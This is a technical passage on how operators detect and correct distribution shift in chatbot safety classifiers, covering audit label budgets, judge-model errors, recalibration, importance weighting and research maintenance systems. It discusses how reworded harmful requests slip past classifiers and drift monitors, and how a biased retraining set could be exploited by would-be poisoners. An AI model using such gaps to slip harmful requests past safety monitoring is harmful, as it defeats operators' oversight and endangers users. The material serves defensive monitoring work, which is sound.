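Pinterest collects 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 labels a day for three policies, enough to detect relative changes of 5%, 6% and 6.5% from week to week. By the team's approximate formula, an operator with a base rate of 0.5% would need about 120,000 random labels a day to detect a 6% relative change, but only about 450 a day to detect a doubling.

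At Facebook, Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2021) had only about 1,000 labels per policy per day, which they pooled over 30 days (*Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*). For some policies, violations were so rare that a whole day's labels contained none. Bootstrapping, the usual way to get an interval, repeatedly draws new samples from the original one, so if the original has no violations, the new samples won't either.

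Their replacement sorts scores into five to ten bands and gives each band a small prior count of violating and non-violating items, so an empty band leaves the rate uncertain instead of zero. In simulations at a prevalence of 0.03%, 30,000 labels gave 95% intervals that were on average 0.04 percentage points wide, which is wider than the prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.26%, neither the replacement nor bootstrapping was accurate with 30,000 labels. The replacement became accurate at 50,000 labels, while bootstrapping needed at least 100,000.

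Pooling hides sudden changes, as the estimators' longer windows do. In a 30-day pool, the first day of Change A would raise the base rate by only 7%, but the change would be visible in the 20 flagged labels that afternoon.

### Errors in the labels

Pinterest can label so many posts because a language model assigns the labels, but the model makes mistakes. As with the classifier, false positives cause most of the error when harm is rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if prevalence is 0.1% and the model wrongly marks 0.1% of benign posts as violations, about half of all measured violations are false.

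The same arithmetic can make an ordinary day look like Change C. Suppose a judge model catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly marks 0.5% of benign ones as harmful. Among 1,000 unflagged requests on an ordinary day, it would report about six as harmful, five of them benign. An accurate reviewer would find six harmful requests in a sample of the same size under Change C.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the standard correction, which is adjusted counting with the judge in place of the classifier. Like adjusted counting with the classifier, it fails if the error rates have changed since they were measured. Dobi and colleagues re-estimate the judge's error rates from human labels on a random part of each audit, and apply the correction only when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge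 Estimation* (2026) asks for intervals on the judge's error rates, because the corrected figure is only as reliable as those rates.

In a small audit, a person can remove the judge's false positives by reading every request it marks as harmful, which is six to ten per 1,000. The only errors left are the few harmful requests that the judge missed. This takes less work than measuring the judge's false-positive rate, and it avoids the sampling error in that measurement. Measuring a rate of 0.5% on 1,000 benign requests leaves a standard error of 0.22 points, which is too large to help with a gap of 0.5 points.

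A judge's errors matter less in the flagged queue if they are independent of the classifier's. The judge described above would label about 10 of 20 flagged requests harmful in Change A and 3 or 4 in Change B. But if, like the classifier, it labelled the thriller questions as real requests, it would label about 10 harmful in Change B too, so a person should read those 20.

People disagree as well. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

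kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Subtracting chance agreement is essential when harm is rare, because two reviewers who each mark a random 1% of requests as harmful agree on 98% of them but have a kappa of zero. Tian and colleagues also compare reviewers with a set of labels from policy specialists. Low agreement between reviewers suggests that the policy is ambiguous. If reviewers agree with each other but not with the specialists, they have misunderstood the policy in the same way.

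If a reviewer mislabels one request in ten in each class, the expected number marked harmful among 20 flagged requests becomes 11 in Change A and 5 in Change B, which are still easy to tell apart. Among 1,000 unflagged requests, the same reviewer would wrongly mark about 100 as harmful, hiding the difference between one and six truly harmful requests. Second and third opinions are best used on the few unflagged requests that any reviewer has marked harmful. In Pinterest's tests, the majority vote of three people scored about three points higher than a single reviewer on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

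### Blocked requests that nobody labels

An audit's results apply only to the traffic it samples. Torabi and colleagues estimate prevalence in the content left after Facebook's automated removals, and they often saw the calibration curve drop at the highest scores. The remaining content was disproportionately benign, as in the earlier log from which reviewers had deleted confirmed harm. An operator could mistake this effect of the platform's own enforcement for a new kind of benign content.

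Pinterest's figure is similarly limited, since it covers only posts that received at least one view. Enforcement can therefore change prevalence even when what people submit stays the same. Meta's measured prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06%–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.09% in early 2025, after the company loosened its policies. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Meta attributed the rise both to more sharing of violating content and to its efforts to reduce enforcement mistakes.

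If the chatbot in the running example blocked every flagged request and audited only the rest, the harmful share of audited requests would triple in Change A, rise sixfold in Change C and stay the same in Change B. The operator would see nothing wrong in Change B, even though the chatbot was blocking 17,850 benign requests a day. Storing a random sample of blocked requests, with their scores, would let the operator audit those too. About 20 a day would be enough to tell Changes A and B apart.

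### Labels under a newer policy

Comparing the audit with the reference assumes that both sets of labels follow the same rules. The earlier policy clause, which reclassified 5,000 benign requests a day as harmful, breaks this assumption. Reviewers who applied the new clause to 1,000 unflagged requests would find about six harmful ones, as in Change C, even though user behaviour had not changed.

Tian and colleagues handle a policy update by having specialists relabel the same reference items under the new rules, so each item has an old and a new label. The operator can do this with 1,000 unflagged reference requests. Finding about six harmful requests would point to the policy, and finding about one would point to Change C.

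Labels can also drift when the written policy does not change. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06%–0.07% to 0.09%–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changed workflows, which altered how reviewers labelled the samples. Two quarters later, violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15%–0.16% to 0.20%–0.21%, which Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes to real-world events. The two increases are similar in size, and the prevalence figures alone do not show whether a rise comes from changed labelling or changed content.

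Pinterest guards against this with two checks on its language model. Tian and colleagues rerun the same model and prompt on a fixed set of specialist-labelled items. Because the items stay the same, any change in quality must come from the system. They also test the model on newly added items, where a drop in quality suggests that content has moved beyond what the model handles well. A smaller operator can do the equivalent by mixing a few hundred old reference requests, unmarked, into each audit batch. If reviewers now label those requests differently, the reference labels need updating before anyone compares them with live traffic.

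## Matching the correction to the diagnosis

If the diagnosis is prior shift, the odds formula corrects every score. How the operator should then set the threshold depends on what the threshold is for.

Some thresholds reflect a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. An operator who thinks blocking a benign request is as bad as letting a harmful one through should block whenever the probability of harm exceeds 0.5. If missing a harmful request is nine times as bad, the threshold should be 0.1. These thresholds apply to true probabilities, so the equivalent thresholds on the old scores change with the base rate. In Change A, an old score of 0.25 now means a 50% chance of harm, so the threshold on the old scores drops from 0.5 to 0.25 for the first operator and from 0.1 to about 0.035 for the second. An operator who corrects the scores instead should keep the original threshold. Lowering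 the threshold as well would apply the correction twice, and the first operator would then block requests with as little as a 25% chance of harm.

A false-positive budget needs no change, because prior shift leaves the scores of benign requests as they were.

Limited review capacity moves the threshold in the opposite direction. Suppose reviewers can read 13,950 requests a day, the number of flags before any change. In Change A they have time for all 5,485 requests in the high band and 8,465 of the 16,365 in the middle band. Even if the operator picks those 8,465 at random, reviewers will find about 8,400 harmful requests a day, up from 4,000, but the share of harmful requests they catch will fall from 80% to 56%. Raising that share would take more reviewers or a better classifier, because recalibrating with the odds formula keeps requests in the same order.

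Calibration does affect the review order when several classifiers feed one queue. *Bandits for Online Calibration*, a 2022 workshop abstract, describes how Meta combines many risk models into one ranking for human review and gives the more reliable models more weight. The models' reliability changes with violation trends, so a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from the results of its own choices, keeps updating the calibration. The abstract reports a 13% gain in Meta's main measure of moderation effectiveness.

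### The same fix applied to Change B

An operator who mistakes Change B for prior shift will estimate a base rate of 1.5% and lower the cut to 0.25. To measure the effect of this mistake, suppose the high band from the earlier examples begins at an old score of 0.50, and a fifth of harmful requests have old scores between 0.25 and 0.50, averaging 0.35. The table shows how many requests the chatbot blocks each day at each cut.

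| | Harmful, cut at 0.50 | Benign, cut at 0.50 | Harmful, cut at 0.25 | Benign, cut at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 1,500 | 995 | 2,500 | 2,852 |
| Change A | 4,500 | 985 | 7,500 | 2,823 |
| Change B | 1,500 | 3,985 | 2,500 | 7,823 |

In Change A, the lower cut stops another 3,000 harmful requests and blocks another 1,838 benign ones, which is what the rule is meant to do. In Change B, it stops another 1,000 harmful requests and blocks another 3,838 benign ones. The share of blocked requests that are harmful has already fallen from 60% to 27% in Change B, and the lower cut reduces it to 24%.

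Under the rule "block above 0.5", nothing should be blocked automatically in Change B, because no score now corresponds to more than a one-in-three chance of harm. The operator should send these requests to reviewers until the classifier can recognise the thriller.

Keeping to a false-positive budget is less drastic, but it lowers the true-positive rate from 80% to about 52%. Benign requests above the flagging threshold have risen from 9,950 to 17,850, and to get back to 9,950 the operator has to raise the threshold until it excludes more than half of the middle band.

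### Why a base rate does not determine the new curve

Even a correct base rate is not enough to recalibrate a classifier, because many calibration curves have the same average. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) studies what can be done with new scores and a new base rate but no new labels. Banks are often in this position, since they can estimate how many borrowers will default without knowing which ones.

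In Change A, for example, the operator could multiply every old probability by the same factor and cap the results at 1, instead of using the odds formula. A factor of 2.09 brings the average to exactly 1.5%. The middle band comes out almost right, at 45.5%, but the high band gets a probability of 100%, although 18% of its requests are benign.

Tasche compared eight methods on an artificial credit score with 17 levels. The old base rate was 1% and the target was 5%, and Tasche deliberately made the new score distribution very different from the old one. Seven methods came within a tenth of a percentage point of the target. The odds formula averaged 6%, because no mixture of the two old classes could have produced the new scores.

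The methods also implied different ranking abilities for the classifier. On the old data, a randomly chosen defaulter outranked a randomly chosen non-defaulter 80% of the time. The capped multiplication implied that this had risen to 95%, and the odds formula implied 93%, although the score had not improved. Tasche therefore favours methods that hit the target and keep the ranking ability at its old value, since a change in the base rate alone does not affect ranking. Five of the eight methods did this, and four of those five produced almost identical curves.

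Fixed ranking ability is still an assumption, and Change B violates it because 10,000 benign requests now rank among the harmful ones. Tasche's analysis does supply a useful check. After prior shift, the corrected scores must average to the new base rate. If the operator uses the estimated rate of 1.5%, both Change A and Change B pass because their scores are identical. If a labelled audit has put the rate at 0.5%, the formula leaves the scores unchanged. In Change B they then average 0.79% rather than 0.5%, which shows that the cause is not prior shift.

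All eight methods compute the new score from the old score alone, so two requests with the same old score always receive the same new score. No method of this kind can separate a film fan from a poisoner if the classifier gave them the same score.

### Reweighting old labels

Covariate shift may need no correction at all, as when a chemistry course doubles the number of borderline requests but each score keeps its meaning. If the mix of texts at a given score has changed, the usual remedy is importance weighting. In the earlier example, two questions about detective novels each got a weight of 200. For real texts, an operator estimates the weights in three steps:

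1. Train a second classifier, as DetectShift does, to tell reference texts from a sample of live ones.
2. For each reference text, take the odds that it is live and multiply them by the number of reference texts divided by the number of live ones. The result is its weight.
3. Refit the calibration curve or the threshold on the old labels, counting each one according to its weight.

With pools of equal size, a reference text that the second classifier rates 80% likely to be live gets a weight of 4.

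Large weights make a set of labels less informative. The effective sample size, (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights), estimates how many equally weighted labels would be as informative. The band around 0.50 held 400 reference requests. With a weight of 200 on two of them and about 1 on the rest, the effective sample size is about 8.

Leong tried importance weighting on the four safety classifiers from the detection benchmark. After an alarm, Leong trained a logistic regression on the safety classifier's embeddings to separate 300 reference texts from the new ones. Leong limited the resulting weights to between 0.1 and 10 and used them to recompute prediction sets meant to contain the true label 90% of the time.

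The method failed for three of the four classifiers. The regression separated the reference texts from live traffic perfectly, so it gave every reference text the minimum weight of 0.1, which amounts to no reweighting. The effective sample size was therefore 300 out of 300, which looks healthy if you check only for small values. The prediction sets recovered at most 10 points of coverage, and at least part of that gain came from a quirk of the formula. The method did better only for DeBERTa, whose coverage rose from 39.5% to 78.5% on paraphrased prompts but by only 2 points on adversarial suffixes.

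The likely cause is that the embeddings have too many dimensions. Llama Guard 3 represents each text with 4,096 numbers, and a regression with that many inputs can nearly always divide a few hundred texts into any two groups. Leong confirmed part of this with a control on Text-Moderation, a small classifier, by randomly splitting reference texts into a pretend old set and a pretend new set. The regression sorted its own training examples with 94% accuracy but did no better than chance on held-out ones, and it pushed 30% of the weights to the minimum even though there was no shift. DeBERTa passed the same control with embeddings of the same length as Text-Moderation's, so length is not the whole explanation.

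Leong then used principal component analysis to reduce the embeddings to the 32 directions in which they varied most. On real jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's coverage collapsed again with 64 directions, and coverage for both models collapsed with 128. Leong did not measure whether coverage also recovered under the other kinds of change.

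These gains are weak evidence that weighting repairs covariate shift, because the labels in Leong's benchmark changed along with the texts. The experiment is more useful as a reason to test the second classifier on held-out texts before trusting its weights. If the classifier performs at chance, the weights are noise. If it separates the pools perfectly, the reference data contain nothing like the new traffic, and no weighting can help.

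### Fresh labels and retraining

When the old labels do not cover the new texts, the operator needs new ones. In Change B, the texts to label are easy to find in the queue of flagged requests. Of every 100, about 37 are questions about the thriller, 18 are harmful and 45 are ordinary benign requests. A few hundred labels from the queue are enough to refit the upper part of the calibration curve, which would put the middle band at 15% and the high band at 27%.

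The refitted probabilities are accurate, but the queue is still full of thriller questions. Clearing it requires retraining the classifier on the new wording so that it can tell these questions from harmful requests. The training set should also include harmful requests that mention the thriller. If every example that mentions it is innocent, the classifier may learn to treat any question that names it as safe, and would-be poisoners could exploit that.

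Change C makes both steps harder. A refitted curve would raise the estimated chance of harm in the low band from 0.10% to 0.61%. This is accurate but gives no useful threshold, because flagging the whole band to catch its 6,000 harmful requests would also flag 980,100 benign ones. Retraining is the only real remedy, and the examples it needs are scarce. Reworded harmful requests make up about 0.5% of unflagged traffic, so collecting 200 of them by random sampling would take about 40,000 labels. An operator can avoid most of that labeling by searching for requests similar to the first few found. Examples collected this way are fine for training but would give a biased estimate of the base rate.

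After concept shift, the labels are out of date. Importance weights cannot help, because the texts are as common as before, so every weight is 1. The operator has to relabel the reference items that the new rule affects and then refit the curve. If the classifier ranks the newly forbidden requests low, the operator also has to retrain the classifier.

### What the repair costs in coverage

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-offs of several of these corrections in systems that act only when a score is high enough and otherwise abstain. Before such a system goes live, it must be certified on a labelled sample that enough of its actions will be correct, in this study at least 90%. Coverage is the share of traffic on which the system acts.

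The data came from CLINC, a collection of short queries to a virtual assistant that has nothing to do with harm. Some of the queries fall outside what the assistant can do. To create prior shift, the team raised the share of these out-of-scope queries to 30%. To change P(y|x), they left the queries alone and turned some confident, correct answers into errors.

| Change | Response | Precision | Coverage |
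|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of queries out of scope | Keep the old threshold | 75.3% | Not given |
| 30% of queries out of scope | Reweight by the true class shares | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of queries out of scope | Reweight by estimated shares | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% conditional change | Recalibrate on new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% conditional change | Recalibrate on new labels | None certified | 0% |

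Reweighting by the true shares restored the promised precision without new labels, but the system then acted on fewer than half of all queries. Reweighting by estimated shares preserved more coverage but missed the 90% target, because the error in the estimated base rate carried over into the guarantee.

The conditional change provided no information that reweighting could use. New labels restored the guarantee at the milder level of damage but not at the stronger one, where too few answers were reliable enough to certify. Monitoring was also slow. With 5% of traffic labelled, it detected a 2.5% conditional change within 2,000 labelled checks in only 11.3% of runs.

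The exact percentages would differ for a safety classifier, and the team placed the errors where the model was most confident, which makes them especially damaging. The pattern should still carry over because it follows from which distribution changed.

An operator who wants a separate guarantee for each harm category needs many more labels. For a 90% target, Priye and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of certifying one group with a true error of 5% requires 179 labelled actions. With fifty groups, each needs 450 labelled actions. If the true error is 9%, which is hard to distinguish from the 10% limit, each of the fifty needs 13,407.

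### Two systems that maintain safety classifiers

Two research systems from 2026 respond to an alarm by collecting labels and updating the classifier, without first determining which kind of shift has occurred.

Regime-Conditional Verification, by Sandoval and Topcu, leaves the safety classifier frozen and adds two logistic regression probes. Each probe uses the classifier's internal state to estimate the probability that its verdict agrees with the operator's written policy. One probe checks items the classifier passed, where the only possible mistake is missed harm, and the other checks items it blocked, where the only possible mistake is overblocking. If the estimated probability is below one half, the system reverses the verdict.

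Across three classifiers and two datasets, the probes caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had missed. The share of safe items blocked fell in three of the six combinations and rose by up to 7 points in the other three. The probes also handled much of the concept shift described earlier, in which a new clause forbade agreeing to help with harmful requests. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the two classifiers that had not trained on the clause came within 1.8 points of the detection rate they reached on familiar clauses, but a gap remained on the other dataset.

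The same probes also work as a drift alarm. A sequential test counts how often they flag a verdict as doubtful and raises an alarm when the count stays above its usual level. The team tested this by mixing one unfamiliar harm category at a time into recorded traffic and gradually raising its share to 30%. The alarm fired in all 100 runs, typically when the new category reached 11.5% of traffic, but it also fired on 14 of 90 streams with no drift. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on scores detected the drift in all 100 runs, slightly later, with no false alarms.

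After an alarm, the system collects 300 labels and refits the probes. It accepts the update only if, on 300 further labels, the true-positive rate has fallen no more than 5 points from its level before the drift and the overblocking rate has risen no more than 5 points. If the update fails, the system enlarges the audit and tries again. After four failed attempts, it recommends retraining the classifier.

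In a separate run of 100 drift episodes, this loop repaired 79 within the label budget, 64 of them on the first attempt. It used a median of 600 labels and a maximum of 1,500. When the team let the audit grow until the data ran out, 87 episodes passed. The other 13 failed at every audit size.

"Repaired" means the system met the standard, and it may already have been close to doing so. The accepted update raised the true-positive rate in 44 of the 79 episodes, left it unchanged in 27 and lowered it in 8. The median change was 1.4 points. Each measurement had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, so a single audit cannot confirm a gain that small.

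The team retrained the classifier in only one episode. Training on 480 labelled items raised its true-positive rate by about 6 points, but the retrained classifier blocked too many safe items in four of five runs. Refitting the probes afterwards corrected this in all five. On the larger test set, the old classifier with refitted probes also met the standard, so retraining may not have been necessary.

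To test repeated drift, the team sent several campaigns in a row against one deployment, adding each repaired category to the reference mixture. Two of the five sequences ended when a new campaign raised no alarm. An audit happens only after an alarm, so nobody can tell whether those campaigns did damage. The probes' estimate of the error rate is reliable only while the probes are calibrated, and a shift may undo that calibration.

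All of these tests simulated drift for one classifier on one dataset. A real chatbot would also require more labels. At a base rate of 0.5%, 300 randomly chosen requests would contain one or two harmful ones, far too few to measure a true-positive rate.

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) updates the classifier itself. It monitors five signals: the general mix of text, attacks on identity groups, the model's uncertainty, its predicted toxicity, and the share of comments that are toxic but missed. If any signal passes its limit, the system retrains the classifier on 800 recent labelled examples. About 35% are toxic comments the model is likely to miss, 25% are toxic attacks on identity groups, 25% are benign comments it is likely to flag, and 15% are cases where it is uncertain. Retraining uses LoRA, which changes only a small set of added parameters. The operator then resets the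 threshold to catch about 85% of toxic comments.

In a test on Civil Comments, the model was trained on earlier comments and tested on later ones. Only three monitors fired, and all three need labels or annotations. Two track identity attacks through human annotations, and one counts missed toxic comments. The four monitors that need neither, which cover text, uncertainty, average predicted toxicity and the share of comments predicted toxic, did not fire. Change C is similar in this respect.

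| Test set | Update | Toxic comments caught | Toxic but missed, share of all comments | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | None | 84.5% | 7.7% | 81.5% |
| Civil Comments | 800 random, balanced examples | 85.0% | 5.0% | 82.4% |
| Civil Comments | 800 selected examples | 87.8% | 6.1% | 83.3% |
| DynaHate | None | 71.1% | 15.9% | 55.7% |
| DynaHate | 800 random, balanced examples | 81.7% | 7.9% | 58.6% |
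| DynaHate | 800 selected examples | 85.2% | 8.1% | 60.1% |

Xin and colleagues acknowledge that random examples led to a smaller share of toxic comments being missed, but argue that selected examples give a better balance. However, the figures for random examples are inconsistent with the others. On a single test set, a method that catches a larger share of toxic comments must also miss fewer of them. The Civil Comments figures imply that half the comments were toxic in the first and third rows, but only a third were toxic in the second row, which reports the random examples. The comparison between random and selected examples is therefore unreliable, but the comparison between selected examples and no update is consistent.

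On Civil Comments, the system caught more toxic comments after the update, and the reported figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 21% of benign comments both before and after. On DynaHate, a set of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers, the implied false-positive rate rose from 63% to 71%. Some of the gain on DynaHate probably came from the new threshold, which the team set on labelled DynaHate examples, while the model without an update kept a threshold from its original data. The paper includes no test of a new threshold alone.

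Neither dataset resembles traffic in which harm is rare, and an update like this leaves the scores uncalibrated. At least 60% of the selected examples are meant to be toxic, which pushes predicted probabilities up. The odds formula cannot correct this, because the system chose examples by content as well as label. The operator needs a random sample of live traffic to recalibrate.

### Three problems that share one unknown

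The corrections so far have needed a new calibration curve, a new base rate or a measure of how often the classifier is right. Moreo proves in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that these are the same problem under dataset shift. A perfect solution to any one of them yields the other two:

- **From calibration to the base rate.** If scores are perfectly calibrated for live traffic, their average is the base rate. Of 400 requests that score 0.25, exactly 100 are harmful, and adding up every score gives the total.
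- **From calibration to accuracy.** Calibrate the flagged and unflagged requests separately. The average score among flagged requests is the share of them that the classifier got right, and one minus the average among unflagged requests is the share it got right there.
- **From the base rate to calibration.** Estimate the base rate among only the requests that share a given score. That figure is the calibrated value of the score.
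- **From accuracy to the base rate.** The classifier's accuracy on flagged requests is their harmful share. Its error rate on unflagged requests is theirs. In Change A, 54.9% of 21,850 plus 0.31% of 978,150 gives 15,000 harmful requests.

Tasche's result that a base rate does not determine the curve is consistent with the third of these, because the proof assumes an estimator that is right for every group of requests with the same score, while Tasche assumes only a figure for traffic as a whole. In Change B, a method that gave the correct harmful share at each score would already have solved the problem.

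The proof shows that the three tasks are equivalent, and no method does any of them perfectly, so an operator who switches tasks must still diagnose the shift. Scores alone do not distinguish Change A from Change B, so the operator cannot determine the base rate, the calibration curve or the accuracy from them. A labelled audit that determines one of these in every score band determines all three.

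Moreo's experiments show how much a method's assumption matters. In the covariate shift experiments, three language models learned to classify reviews from one source (IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes or Yelp) and were then tested on a growing share of reviews from another. Four specialised calibrators, two of them built for covariate shift, did worse overall than ordinary Platt scaling fitted to the old labels. But the two built for covariate shift consistently beat Platt scaling on the largest change of topic, from Yelp's business reviews to film reviews. Expectation-maximisation, which assumes prior shift, also performed poorly. In the prior shift experiments, on ten tables of numerical data, all four calibrators beat Platt scaling, and the only one designed for prior shift did best by a wide margin.

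A correction that assumes the wrong kind of shift can thus be worse than none, whereas a calibration curve refitted on labels from a fresh random sample is right under every diagnosis. For each diagnosis, the table gives the adequate correction that takes the least effort and the consequence of a mistake, using the running example's numbers where they apply.

| Diagnosis | Correction | Damage if the diagnosis is wrong |
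|---|---|---|
| Prior shift | Apply the odds formula. Move cuts that refer to a probability and keep those set by a false-positive budget. | If the cause is benign requests that look harmful, as in Change B, benign blocks rise from 3,985 to 7,823 a day. |
| Covariate shift that leaves the calibration curve intact | Leave the scores and cuts alone, and plan for a different review load. | If the base rate has tripled, as in Change A, keeping the cut at 0.50 lets through 3,000 harmful requests a day that the rule would block. |
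| Covariate shift that moves the curve, as in Change B | Reweight old labels if they cover the new texts, and otherwise buy fresh ones. Retrain on the new wording, and raise the flagging threshold in the meantime. | If the cause is Change A, raising the flagging threshold to 0.50 misses 10,500 harmful requests a day instead of 3,000. |
| Class-conditional shift, as in Change C | Search unflagged traffic for missed harm, retrain on it, then recalibrate. | If the operator concludes that nothing has changed, 6,000 harmful requests a day get through instead of 1,000. |
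| Concept shift | Relabel the reference data under the new rules, then refit or retrain. | If the operator keeps the old labels, 5,950 requests a day that break the new rules get through, and tests on the old labels show no problem. |
| Classifier updated, traffic unchanged | Score the stored reference texts with the new version and refit the curve. | If the operator blames the traffic, a drop in scores looks like a drop in harm. |
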